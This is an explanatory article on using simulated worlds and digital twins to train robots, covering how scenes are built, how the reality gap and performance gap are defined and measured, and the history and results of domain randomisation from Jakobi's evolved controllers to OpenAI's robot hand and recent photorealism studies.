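# Digital twins and simulated environments as training data: how the choices made in building a simulated world shape what AI systems learn

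## What simulated training data is and how the gap to reality is measured

Simulated training data come from a computer imitation of some part of the world, and engineers use them to train AI systems that will later work in the real world. A robot arm can practise on simulated drawers, a car's vision system can learn what pedestrians look like from rendered streets, and a weather model can learn from an atmosphere computed by another program. The main attraction is lower cost, because recording real data takes people, hardware and time, and the recordings then have to be labelled. A simulation produces the labels along with the data, and a simulated robot that falls over doesn't need repair.

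*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulation as an imitation of a system that could exist in the real world, and a simulator as the program that runs it. Running the simulator produces a trace, a record of how the imitated system behaves over time, and these traces are the training data. Synthetic data is a broader term for any data generated by a model rather than recorded by a sensor. In *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Physical Intelligence Team divides synthetic data into two kinds. "Simulated" data come from a physics engine, a program that computes motion and contact from written equations, while "generated" data come from a neural network trained on examples.

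A simulated world contains only what its builders thought to include. Engineers broadly accept that these choices limit what a system trained there can do outside the simulation. Some philosophers of technology hold that the choices also influence what people and machines treat as real. The claim about limits is easier to test, for example by checking whether a robot trained in simulation can open a real drawer.

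### From an empty scene to a trained model

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to open kitchen drawers. She needs a policy, a learned rule that turns what the arm senses into movements. She begins with a scene that has only a floor and gravity.

She fills it from an asset library, a stock of ready-made 3D objects, materials and sometimes people. Public collections such as ShapeNet and the Unity Asset Store offer many of these, and she can add scans of real rooms, or objects made by a generative model. These assets determine what the world contains, so if the library has no drawer with a recessed grip, the robot will never encounter one in training. A builder can also choose assets to make up for shortages in real data. Liu and David report that Bu and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to render fire hydrants and crosswalks, which are scarce in ordinary street data.

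Then she names the objects in the scene. The rendering software tracks which object lies behind each pixel, so every image comes with an exact outline of every object, which people have to draw by hand on real photographs. Engineers call such labels ground truth, meaning the values that count as correct when they train or score a model. Exact labels can still reflect a bad decision. If she labels the handle as part of the drawer, none of the thousands of outlines will mark a handle separately. For a robot, the most important label is often the one that marks an attempt as a success, and it is tempting to base it on whatever is easy to check in the simulator. In one example from *Physical AI*, a part counts as inserted because it reached the right depth, although it would not have held in a real fixture.

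The drawer also needs physics: a mass, a friction coefficient, an axis to slide along, a limit where it stops, and a collision shape, which is the simplified solid that the engine uses to work out what touches what. A cabinet that looks perfect is useless for practice if the axis is in the wrong place. The choice of engine matters too. MuJoCo, a widely used one, softens contacts to keep the calculation smooth, which lets solid objects overlap slightly. This is harmless for many tasks, but it can matter a lot when pushing a peg into a tight hole, because the simulated peg may slide all the way in where a real one would jam.

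Whoever places the objects in a simulated world also decides how often each arrangement occurs. Hand-built rooms tend to be few and tidy. Starting a robot arm directly in front of a handle leaves out awkward approaches, and ending an attempt as soon as the gripper slips leaves out the recovery that the robot will need later. The frequencies can also shift unintentionally. MimicGen, a system for multiplying demonstrations, turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new object positions and keeping the ones that succeeded in simulation. The filter makes sense, but it leaves few failures in the dataset, and so few recoveries from failure.

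Lights, surface textures and a virtual camera give the scene its appearance. Photorealism means that the images look like photographs, not that the drawer has the right friction or that the kitchen is typical. Rendering from scans has brought appearance fairly close to reality. In the SplatSim experiments, policies trained only on such images succeeded 86.25% of the time on a real robot, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

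At each step, the simulator computes the next state of the scene from the current state and the arm's action, renders what the camera would see, and stores the result. The actions may come from a planning program, human demonstrations or the arm's own trial and error. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce labels or demonstrated actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a reward when the drawer opens. The engineer then copies the trained policy onto the real arm, where it has only cameras and joint sensors, without the exact positions and contact forces that she could read from the simulator.

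Every builder of a training world makes five representation choices, on purpose or by default: contents, labels, appearance, physics and frequencies. The builder no longer has to be a person. In SceneSmith, one of several recent systems that *Physical AI* covers, AI agents design and criticise a room in stages, while a model that takes images and text estimates each object's mass and material from how it looks. A typical room holds about 71 objects, compared with 11 to 23 in earlier generators, and 95.6% of the objects stay where the agents put them once the physics engine starts. This is a weak test, because objects can stay in place even if their estimated masses are wrong for a task that depends on force or friction.

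In Agentic RSR, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built simulated scenes from videos of robot workspaces and developed control programs inside them. The programs succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on the real robots. Reconstructing whole worlds from video remains difficult. On the Video2World benchmark, the best of nine agent systems reached 25.5% task success, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help.

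### Digital twins, strict and loose

Vendors and researchers often call a detailed simulated scene a digital twin, a term that began with a narrower meaning. The idea goes back to a slide that Michael Grieves showed at the University of Michigan in 2002, with a real space, a virtual space and links carrying data in both directions. The name came from planning work at NASA around 2010, according to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). In an early and much-cited definition from 2012, Glaessgen and Stargel described a digital twin as an "ultra-realistic" simulation of one particular vehicle or system as built. It combines physical models with sensor updates and the history of the fleet to "mirror the life" of its counterpart.

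Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, define a twin even more strictly, as a set of information that "fully describes a potential or actual physical manufactured product", from the atomic level up to its overall geometry. Ideally, an inspector could learn from the twin anything she could learn from the product. Because the product may be only "potential", the definition includes prototype twins, which exist before there is a physical object to link them to.

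Definitions have multiplied since. Korenhof, Blok and Kloppenburg (2021), in *Steering Representations*, compared the most-cited and most recent technical articles, found no uniform definition, and settled for five traits that the descriptions tend to share. A jet engine makes them concrete:

- Real-time: data flow from the engine to the twin, so that the twin follows the engine's current state.
- High-fidelity: the twin represents the engine realistically and in detail.
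- Predictive: engineers can use it to forecast wear or failure.
- Prescriptive: it contains a standard for how the engine ought to run, and flags departures from it.
- Feedback: the results go back to the engine, through automatic control or through people's decisions.

An ordinary model may have one or two of these five features. Korenhof and colleagues think a model with all five is probably a digital twin, and they argue that the last two make it a means of steering the thing it represents. The National Academies also make two-way interaction central to their definition and insist that a twin is more than simulation and modelling.

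Under a stricter vocabulary, a digital twin is a copy that exchanges data with the real object automatically in both directions. Many of the "twins" on which engineers train robots do not meet this definition. For example, someone scans a kitchen, converts the scan into a simulated scene and trains a policy in it, but the scene does not change when the owner moves the kettle. This is a digital model. If data flow automatically only from the object to the copy, the copy is a digital shadow.

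However, Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, surveyed 22 studies that used twins to train AI and classed 19 as genuine twins, two as shadows and one as a model. But they excluded studies with no twin or an unclear one, so their count does not show how loosely people use the word elsewhere. Half of the sample also concerns communication networks, where a live data link is much easier to get than in a kitchen.

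A faithful copy of one place is not always the best training environment. *Physical AI* reports an experiment with "digital cousins", scenes that keep what matters for interaction in a real room, such as where things stand and how they open, without copying it exactly. Policies trained across a set of cousins succeeded 90% of the time in the original room, compared with 25% for policies trained on a single faithful twin. Replicas can still help. In another project, RialTo, further training inside a replica of the robot's own workplace raised success by an average of 67% over baselines, in trials with displaced objects and other disturbances. Training on only one fixed version of the world seems to be what hurts performance.

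### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the distance between simulation and reality a formal definition. They treat a robot and its surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything. It needs a few symbols:

- $s_t$ is the state at time $t$: where everything is and how fast it is moving.
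- $a_t$ is the robot's action, and $z_t$ is what its sensors report.
- $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the dynamics, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action.
- $O(z_t\mid s_t)$ is the observation model, the probability of each possible sensor reading given the state.

Reality has its own dynamics and observation model, $T_{\text{real}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$. The simulator has approximations of them, $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{sim}}$. Writing $M_{\text{real}}$ for the real environment and $S_{\text{real}}$ for its states, the dynamics gap is

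$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_{\text{real}}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

and the perception gap is

$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_{\text{real}}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

$D$ is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the dot stands for all possible outcomes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over situations that occur in reality. If the arm pulls a drawer with a certain force, the drawer might move about 12 cm in the simulator but about 9 cm in the real kitchen. $D$ measures that difference, and averaging it over all the pulls that a real robot makes gives the dynamics gap. For the perception gap, $D$ compares the rendered image with the camera's image of the drawer in the same position.

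Both quantities describe environments. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy $\pi$. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the score that the policy can expect in environment $M$:

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad G_{\text{perf}}=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|.$$

$R$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy chooses each action based on its estimate of the state, which it builds from earlier observations and actions. If the only reward is a single 1 for an open drawer, $J$ without discounting is the success rate.

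The two formulas for the reality gap don't cover all five choices. Physics belongs to the dynamics gap and appearance to the perception gap. But both formulas compare simulation and reality over one shared set of states, so they leave out, for example, a child-safety latch that the simulated kitchen cannot represent. They also don't account for how often the policy met each situation in training. *Physical AI* therefore adds a distribution gap, for objects, layouts and tasks that training did not cover, and an objective gap, for attempts that count as successes in the simulator but would be failures in reality. Contents and frequencies belong mostly to the distribution gap, and the labelling of success to the objective gap.

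Aljalbout and colleagues argue that removing the reality gap completely is neither feasible nor necessary. A policy can work well in the real world despite errors in its simulator if it is robust to them, and they consider it more important to shrink the performance gap. One common method is domain randomisation, which varies a simulation's appearance or physics so widely that the real world falls within the range covered in training. Some errors also matter more than others. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots pushing objects across a flat surface in which better physics helped more than better images, and the best policies could still distinguish simulated images from real ones.

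### Where the gap comes from

It is a mistake, Aljalbout and colleagues write, to treat the reality gap as one thing. They sort its sources into four areas and give a typical symptom for each. The main ones are these:

| Area | Source | Usual simplification | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Rigid bodies | Parts and objects never bend | Unexpected behaviour with soft objects |
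| Dynamics | Contact | Point contacts, simple friction | Objects slip out of the grasp |
| Dynamics | Parameters | Inaccurate mass or friction | Movements overshoot or fall short |
| Dynamics | Numerical integration | Time advances in discrete steps | Performance declines over long tasks |
| Dynamics | Human behaviour | A few preset motions | The policy relies on reactions that real people don't have |
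| Dynamics | Wear and heat | Parts never age | Performance drifts, vibrations appear |
| Perception | Sensors | Idealised cameras and laser scanners | Readings look unlike those in training |
| Perception | Sensor noise | Simple random noise of fixed strength | Failure when noise depends on the situation |
| Perception | Surroundings | Coarse objects, generic materials | The robot misses objects or gets lost |
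| Actuation | Motors | Instant, exact response | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement |
| Actuation | Low-level control | No manufacturer's filters | Commands produce the wrong motion |
| System design | Communication | No delays or lost messages | Freezing or slowdown |
| System design | Safety mechanisms | No virtual walls | The policy fails to react to them |

A small simulator error can have serious effects in reinforcement learning, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that exploits the error. If objects overlap slightly, or stick where they should slide, a policy may come to depend on these flaws. One check that takes little compute is to replay successful attempts with smaller time steps and stricter solver settings, and discard those that no longer work.

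Errors also compound, because one mistake takes the robot into a position that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. If a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, its extra error relative to the expert over $N$ steps can grow as $N^2\varepsilon$, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra error.

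### Reading the scores

Take three policies for the drawer, with invented success rates:

| Policy | In simulation | In reality | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Someone choosing by simulation score alone would pick A, which is only the second-best robot in reality. Choosing by the smallest gap is worse, because it selects C, which has no gap but opens only one drawer in ten in both simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer as finding the policy that minimises the performance gap, and taken literally, that formula also selects C. They are unlikely to mean this, since they also list real-world success among their measures, but the gap is of little use without the real-world score.

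Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient to measure, across several policies, whether better scores in simulation go with better scores in reality. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns of scores, and a value near 1 should mean that the simulator is a good guide. For A, B and C it is about 0.93, even though the simulator puts the two best policies in the wrong order. Most of the correlation comes from C, which does much worse than the other two in both columns.

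The mean maximum rank violation, a measure from SIMPLER (a set of simulated copies of real robot test setups), is better suited to this problem. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these values across all policies, so a simulator that ranked every pair correctly would score 0. Here, A and B each contribute 0.15 and C contributes 0, which gives an average of 0.10.

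When a policy does badly on the real arm, engineers still need to know which choice was at fault. Replay error helps here. They record a real run, feed the same actions into the simulator and average the distance between simulated and real states over the $N$ steps of the run:

$$E_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\rVert_2.$$

Because the actions are fixed in advance, the simulated camera doesn't affect the result, so a large error suggests a problem with the simulated physics or motors rather than with how the scene looks.

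All of these measures need hardware trials, which simulation was meant to avoid. *Physical AI* describes SureSim, a statistical method that modestly reduces the number needed. It uses a small set of paired trials, run both in simulation and in reality, to estimate the simulator's bias and correct the results of a much larger batch of simulated trials. It needs 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on hardware alone to reach a confidence interval of similar width. The correction holds only for the policies and conditions in the paired trials, so a robot that moves to a different kitchen needs new paired trials.

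## Deliberately unrealistic images: blocks on a table and a robot hand

One way to deal with the reality gap is to build a better simulator. Another is domain randomisation, which can work with a crude one. Its best-known results date from 2017 to 2019, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI and their collaborators trained a vision system on images of garishly coloured simulated blocks, and trained a robot hand in simulations with randomly altered physics. The idea is about twenty years older and came from researchers who used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers.

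### Evolution finds the simulator's mistakes

In evolutionary robotics, a program creates a population of small neural networks, scores each on how well it controls a robot, and makes new networks by combining or copying the high scorers with random changes. Scoring every network on a real robot takes a very long time, so researchers turned to simulation. Evolution can exploit a simulator's flaws, just as reinforcement learning does.

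In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how this depends on the noise in a simulation. They worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with infrared and light sensors, and fitted their simulator's equations to measurements from the real machine. Then they evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. Some runs had no noise, some had the amount they had observed on the real robot, and some had double that, with five runs for each combination of task and noise. Finally they loaded the evolved controllers onto the robot and marked, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation:

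| Noise in the simulation | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As observed | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and the samples small, but the individual failures are easy to understand. In its noise-free simulation, one controller circled the arena endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real Khepera never turned the same way twice, so it couldn't settle into that circuit. It ran into things because its network was blind on one side.

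Too much noise caused a different problem. One light-seeking controller used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings fell just short of the level needed to move it forward. In the simulation, the doubled noise kept pushing the readings above that level, so the robot advanced. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and made very little progress.

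Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that evolution can exploit constant noise like any other regularity. He proposed dividing a simulation into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions between robot and surroundings that the designer has modelled and wants the controller to use. The "implementation aspects" are everything else the program needs to run, and they have no basis in reality. The designer varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them can't succeed consistently. The designer also varies the base set, but only enough to cover the likely errors in the model.

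In Jakobi's first test, a Khepera robot had to drive up the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at the junction. Jakobi simulated the maze as two separate straight corridors with no junction. When the robot reached the end of the first, it reappeared in the middle of the second, facing a wall. This left an unbroken wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the infrared readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, and the controllers evolved not to rely on them.

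The simulation took about 300 lines of code, and four hours of computing replaced roughly 17 months of evolution on hardware. The real robot then completed all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm.

In a second test, a robot with a camera at Sussex University had to steer towards a white triangle and not a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, the simulator gave any value from 0 to 13 to a pixel that pointed at a black wall, 14 or 15 to one that pointed at a shape, and any value to one that pointed at the floor or ceiling. Controllers evolved in this crude world could do the task on the real robot under the flashing lamps. Earlier controllers, which had evolved on the real robot, were about 80% reliable in good light but failed completely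 under the lamps. The two sets of networks also differed in design, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference. Jakobi also described the method's main limit, which is that no reliable controller evolves if the variation is too great.

### Blocks in random colours

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks and camera images. Their network took a single webcam image of a table and returned the coordinates of one object on it. There were eight possible objects, all simple shapes such as a cone, a cube and a hexagonal prism, and the team trained a separate detector for each. They used MuJoCo's built-in renderer, which isn't meant to look realistic, and changed the following for every training image:

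- the number of other objects on the table (from none to ten) and their shapes
- the position of every object on the table
- the surface of every object, the table, the floor, the background and the robot, which could be a flat random colour, a gradient between two colours or a chequered pattern
- the number of lights, and their position, direction and highlights
- the camera, which moved within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, turned by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in each direction and changed its field of view by up to 5%
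- the type and amount of noise in the image.

The table stayed at one height, and each object kept its true shape and size.

For the test, the team took 480 photographs of real objects, 60 for each shape, without controlling the lighting or clearing the tape and wires off the floor. The detectors located objects to within 1.5 cm on average. Averaged over the eight shapes, the published errors are about 1.0 cm for an object alone on the table, 1.2 cm with other objects present, and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid it. The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, but the accuracy on real photographs was similar to that of older methods that matched higher-resolution photographs against stored 3D models.

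The detectors were good enough for a robot to use. Using two of the most consistent detectors, a Fetch robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter. With a detector trained on a can of Spam, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, although the surrounding groceries had never appeared in training.

To find out which kinds of variation mattered, Tobin and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the error on real photographs, in centimetres:

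| Training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera fixed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Adding image noise made almost no difference, and moving the camera helped a little. Leaving other objects out of the training images made the detector far less accurate when the real table held more than one object, presumably because a detector trained only on images of one object doesn't have to learn to tell its target from other objects.

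Accuracy also depended on the number of surface patterns. With 10,000 training images, it fell sharply when the team used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting. With 1,000 sets, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so at that scale new textures helped more than new arrangements of objects.

The team was surprised to find that the network did not need to learn first from ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. With plenty of simulated images, a network that started from random values did nearly as well as one already trained on ImageNet, and it often produced the best detector for a given shape. ImageNet training did help when training images were scarce, and 5,000 were then enough for fairly accurate results. According to the paper, this work was the first time a deep network trained only on simulated colour images had transferred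 to the real world for controlling a robot.

### Why it works, and when the ranges are wrong

A feature that varies at random can't help to predict the answer, so training removes it from the prediction. A simple model shows how. Suppose a network estimates a block's position $y$ from two features: $s$, which depends on the block's edges, and $c$, which depends on its colour. The estimate is $w_s s + w_c c$, and training adjusts the weights $w_s$ and $w_c$. If the builder draws the colour at random, independently of everything else and with an average value of zero, the expected squared error is

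$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_s s-w_c c)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_s s)^2\big]+w_c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c).$$

The last term can only add to the error, and it disappears when $w_c=0$, so training pushes the colour weight to zero. If every simulated block were red and everything else grey, colour would predict position very well. The network would learn to rely on it and then fail on a blue block.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes this in general terms. An image depends on relevant properties $x$, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones $e$, such as its texture. If the label doesn't depend on $e$, training on images with random $e$ encourages predictions that ignore $e$.

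Friction doesn't meet this condition, because how hard a robot should grip depends on how slippery the object is. A policy trained with random friction must either choose actions that work across the whole range or estimate the friction as it goes along.

Take a gripper that holds a block weighing 2 newtons (about 200 grams) between two fingers. If each finger presses with force $F$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the two contacts can together support $2\mu F$. The block therefore stays put if $F\ge 1/\mu$. The real coefficient is 0.5, so the real block needs 2 newtons from each finger. Suppose the policy uses one fixed grip, loses many points for dropping the block and loses a few for every newton it applies. It will learn the lightest grip that holds at the lowest friction it has met:

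| Friction range in training | Learned grip | Result on the real block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.25 N | The block slips out |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 N | The grip holds, with a margin of 25% |
| 0.05 to 2.0 | 20 N | The grip holds, at ten times the force needed |

The policy trained on the first range never drops a block in simulation, so its simulated score doesn't reveal a problem. The third range includes the real friction value, but it trains the policy to grip so hard that it might crush a paper cup. If the gripper's motors could apply only 10 newtons, it couldn't hold a block at the lowest frictions in that range.

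A policy with memory can start with a light grip, detect that the block is slipping and tighten its fingers, so a wide range reduces its performance much less.

### A block in a robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, gave their policy such a memory. Their team at OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. The task was to turn a block in the palm to a target orientation, then to another, until the hand dropped it, took more than 80 seconds over one target or completed 50 turns in a row. At the start of each simulated attempt, the team drew new physical properties, many of them centred on values from calibrating the real hand:

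| Property | Variation |
|---|---|
| Object size | 0.95 to 1.05 times |
| Mass of the object and parts of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Motor force gain | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | Random shift on a scale of 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | Random shift on a scale of 0.4 m/s² |

They also imitated several effects that the physics engine left out, including slack in the motors, delayed commands and tracking markers that briefly vanish. They added small random pushes on the object to represent any other missing effects.

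To see what all this was worth, the team trained five policies, four of them without some or all of the variation, and gave each ten attempts on the real hand:

| Training | Median turns in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No imitation of missing effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No variation at all | 0 | 1.1 |

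Ten attempts is a small number, and even the best policy managed anything from 1 turn to 50, but the drop from 13 to 0 is too large to put down to luck. The best policy still did much better in simulation, where its median was 50. Variation also made training much slower. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience in a fixed simulation, and reaching the same level in the fully varied one took about 100 years. On OpenAI's computers, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

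Memory was important. Policies without it had medians of 3 and 3.5 on the real hand and often got stuck. After the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, researchers could predict from its internal state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the network to record size.

In some attempts, cameras and a vision network replaced the tracking markers on the block. The median fell only slightly, to 11.5, even though the network had learned entirely from rendered images with random materials and lighting.

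### Ranges that widen by themselves

A year later, the same policy on the same kind of hand managed a median of 2 turns, down from 13. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) attributed the drop to changes they had since made to the hardware and the simulation. People had tuned the simulation's ranges by hand over months, and those ranges suited one machine in one condition.

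Their replacement, automatic domain randomisation, sets the ranges during training:

1. Start with a single environment, in which every property has its measured value.
2. Choose one property, such as friction, and set it to one end of its current range. Draw the others at random from theirs.
3. Run the policy there and record its score. Repeat until there are enough scores to average.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

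The simulated world therefore gets harder only as the policy improves. Policies that started on wide, fixed ranges took much longer to train, and the wider the range, the longer they took. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² (on Earth it is 9.8) and the mass of the cube between 36 and 158 grams.

To express the overall width of the ranges in a single number, the team averaged the logarithms of the individual widths. For $d$ properties with lower ends $\phi_i^L$ and upper ends $\phi_i^H$, this is

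$$H=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big).$$

A larger $H$ means wider ranges. Before moving on to the Rubik's Cube, the team tested policies on the old block task:

| Training | Width $H$ | Mean turns in simulation | Median turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 2 |
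| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with hand-set ranges and the one trained with "large" automatic ranges, because both had the same training time and settings. The hand-set policy scored slightly higher in simulation, but on the real hand it managed 1 turn, compared with 11.5 for the automatic one. The XL and XXL policies had wider ranges but also trained for longer and on more computers, so their results can't be attributed to the ranges alone.

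For the Rubik's Cube, an ordinary solving program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out by rotating the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The test sequence took 43 such steps. In ten attempts, the best policy got at least halfway six times (60%) and finished twice (20%). It did this with a cube whose built-in sensors measured how far each face had turned. When the policy had to rely on cameras for that measurement too, it got halfway twice and never finished. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged fewer than two steps.

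The vision network's results show that a good score in simulation can be misleading. Without randomisation, the network estimated the cube's orientation to within 4 degrees on rendered images, but it was off by 129 degrees on real ones, which made its estimates useless. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on rendered images and 7.8 on real ones.

Akkaya and colleagues also found signs that the policy adjusted to whichever world it was in. In simulation, its flips became about 1.6 seconds faster during an attempt, and erasing its memory partway through slowed them again. The real hand kept working, at least for several moves, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a plush giraffe. They didn't measure success rates under these conditions.

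### Somebody decides what varies

People who randomly vary a simulated world still have to decide which properties don't matter. Tobin and colleagues could safely train their system to ignore colour because colour is irrelevant to finding a cube on a table. The same training would ruin a robot that picks ripe tomatoes, because it needs colour. With Jakobi's base set, the designer makes this kind of decision openly by listing in advance what the controller may rely on.

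Properties that people leave off the list can matter just as much. The OpenAI team tried their 2018 method on a ball and got only a few turns in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they hadn't varied any of the simulator's settings for rolling. It may also be because a ball is more sensitive to small details that the simulation left out, such as screw holes in the hand. Automatic randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because it widens the ranges of listed properties but can't add new ones.

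The limits of the simulator affected which senses the robot could use. The Shadow hand's fingertips have touch sensors that measure the pressure of a fluid, but that pressure also changes with the weather and the temperature. The team didn't think it could simulate the readings well, so it withheld them from the policy, and the robot turned the block without a sense of touch.

The team made some of the adjustments in the real world. In 2018 the vision system worked better with a white background and a block wiped clean between attempts. For the camera-only Rubik's Cube, the team cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that a single image could show which way a face had turned.

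Although their images were deliberately unrealistic, they made their model of the hand as accurate as they reasonably could. Before training on the Rubik's Cube, they added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and adjusted the model until its joints moved more like the real ones. This improved performance significantly.

### Walking robots, and why hands are harder

Varying the simulated physics has worked particularly well for walking robots. In an early example, *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi used one of his minimal simulations to evolve controllers for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* varied the simulated body of a four-legged robot with flexible parts. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit this with very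 robust four-legged walking over difficult ground and, more recently, progress on two legs. Policies trained in simulation have also flown racing drones faster than human champions.

Engineers often combine random variation with a learned model of the motors. They record motor commands and responses on the real robot, train a small neural network to predict the responses from the commands, and replace the simulator's idealised motor with that network. Random variation then only has to cover the learned model's remaining errors.

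Walking is in some ways easier to learn in simulation than handling objects. A robot can walk using only its joint and balance sensors, so the difference between rendered and real images need not matter. Its feet also make fairly simple contact with the ground, and the next step can correct a slight slip. A hand turning a block makes many contacts at once, and one bad slip ends the attempt.

The simulator's equations are also weakest at modeling contact. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real surfaces deform under pressure, that the friction between them changes with speed, and that they can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Random variation can make up for only some of this. If the equation for friction has no term for speed, no choice of coefficient will make friction change with speed. Similarly, a simulator that treats every object as rigid can't produce a crumpling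 cloth, however widely it varies the cloth's weight.

Random colours and lights are enough to train a vision system to find a solid shape on a table. Homes and warehouses are harder because they also contain glass, shadows, reflections and clutter, and their objects appear in particular combinations that random textures don't reproduce. Aljalbout and colleagues still list photorealistic rendering, contact and deformation among the unsolved problems.

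### Realism against variety since 2025

Photorealistic scenes are much easier to make than they were in 2017, so builders no longer have to choose between realism and variety. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what each contributes. Their humanoid robot had to lift an object, such as a red plug, out of a deep bin and put it in a neighbouring one. In the basic simulation, the arm went to the object and picked it up. In a second version, the object jumped by 2 to 20 cm in each direction just before the grasp and could turn to any angle, so the recorded motion included the arm's recovery. A third version added a photorealistic background made from a scan of the real room.

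The team trained two models on each version, without any real examples of the task. ACT is the weaker of the two, while π0 had already learned from a large amount of other robot data. The table gives success within three tries:

| Simulated training data | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% | 55% |
| With objects that move | 15% | 70% |
| With objects that move and a photorealistic room | 25% | 75% |

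Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial is 5 percentage points. For π0, the moving objects added three successes and the photorealistic room added one. The success rate on the first try stayed at 60% when the photorealistic room was added. In a robustness test, a person suddenly moved the object during an attempt. A π0 model trained on the basic simulation and 35 human demonstrations succeeded 25% of the time. Adding moving objects to the simulation raised this to 60%, and adding the photorealistic room left it at 60%.

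This result and the "digital cousins" experiment in the previous section both suggest that variety matters more. But the first result comes from one task and one robot, and the team never tested the photorealistic room without the moving objects, so the room's value on its own is unknown.

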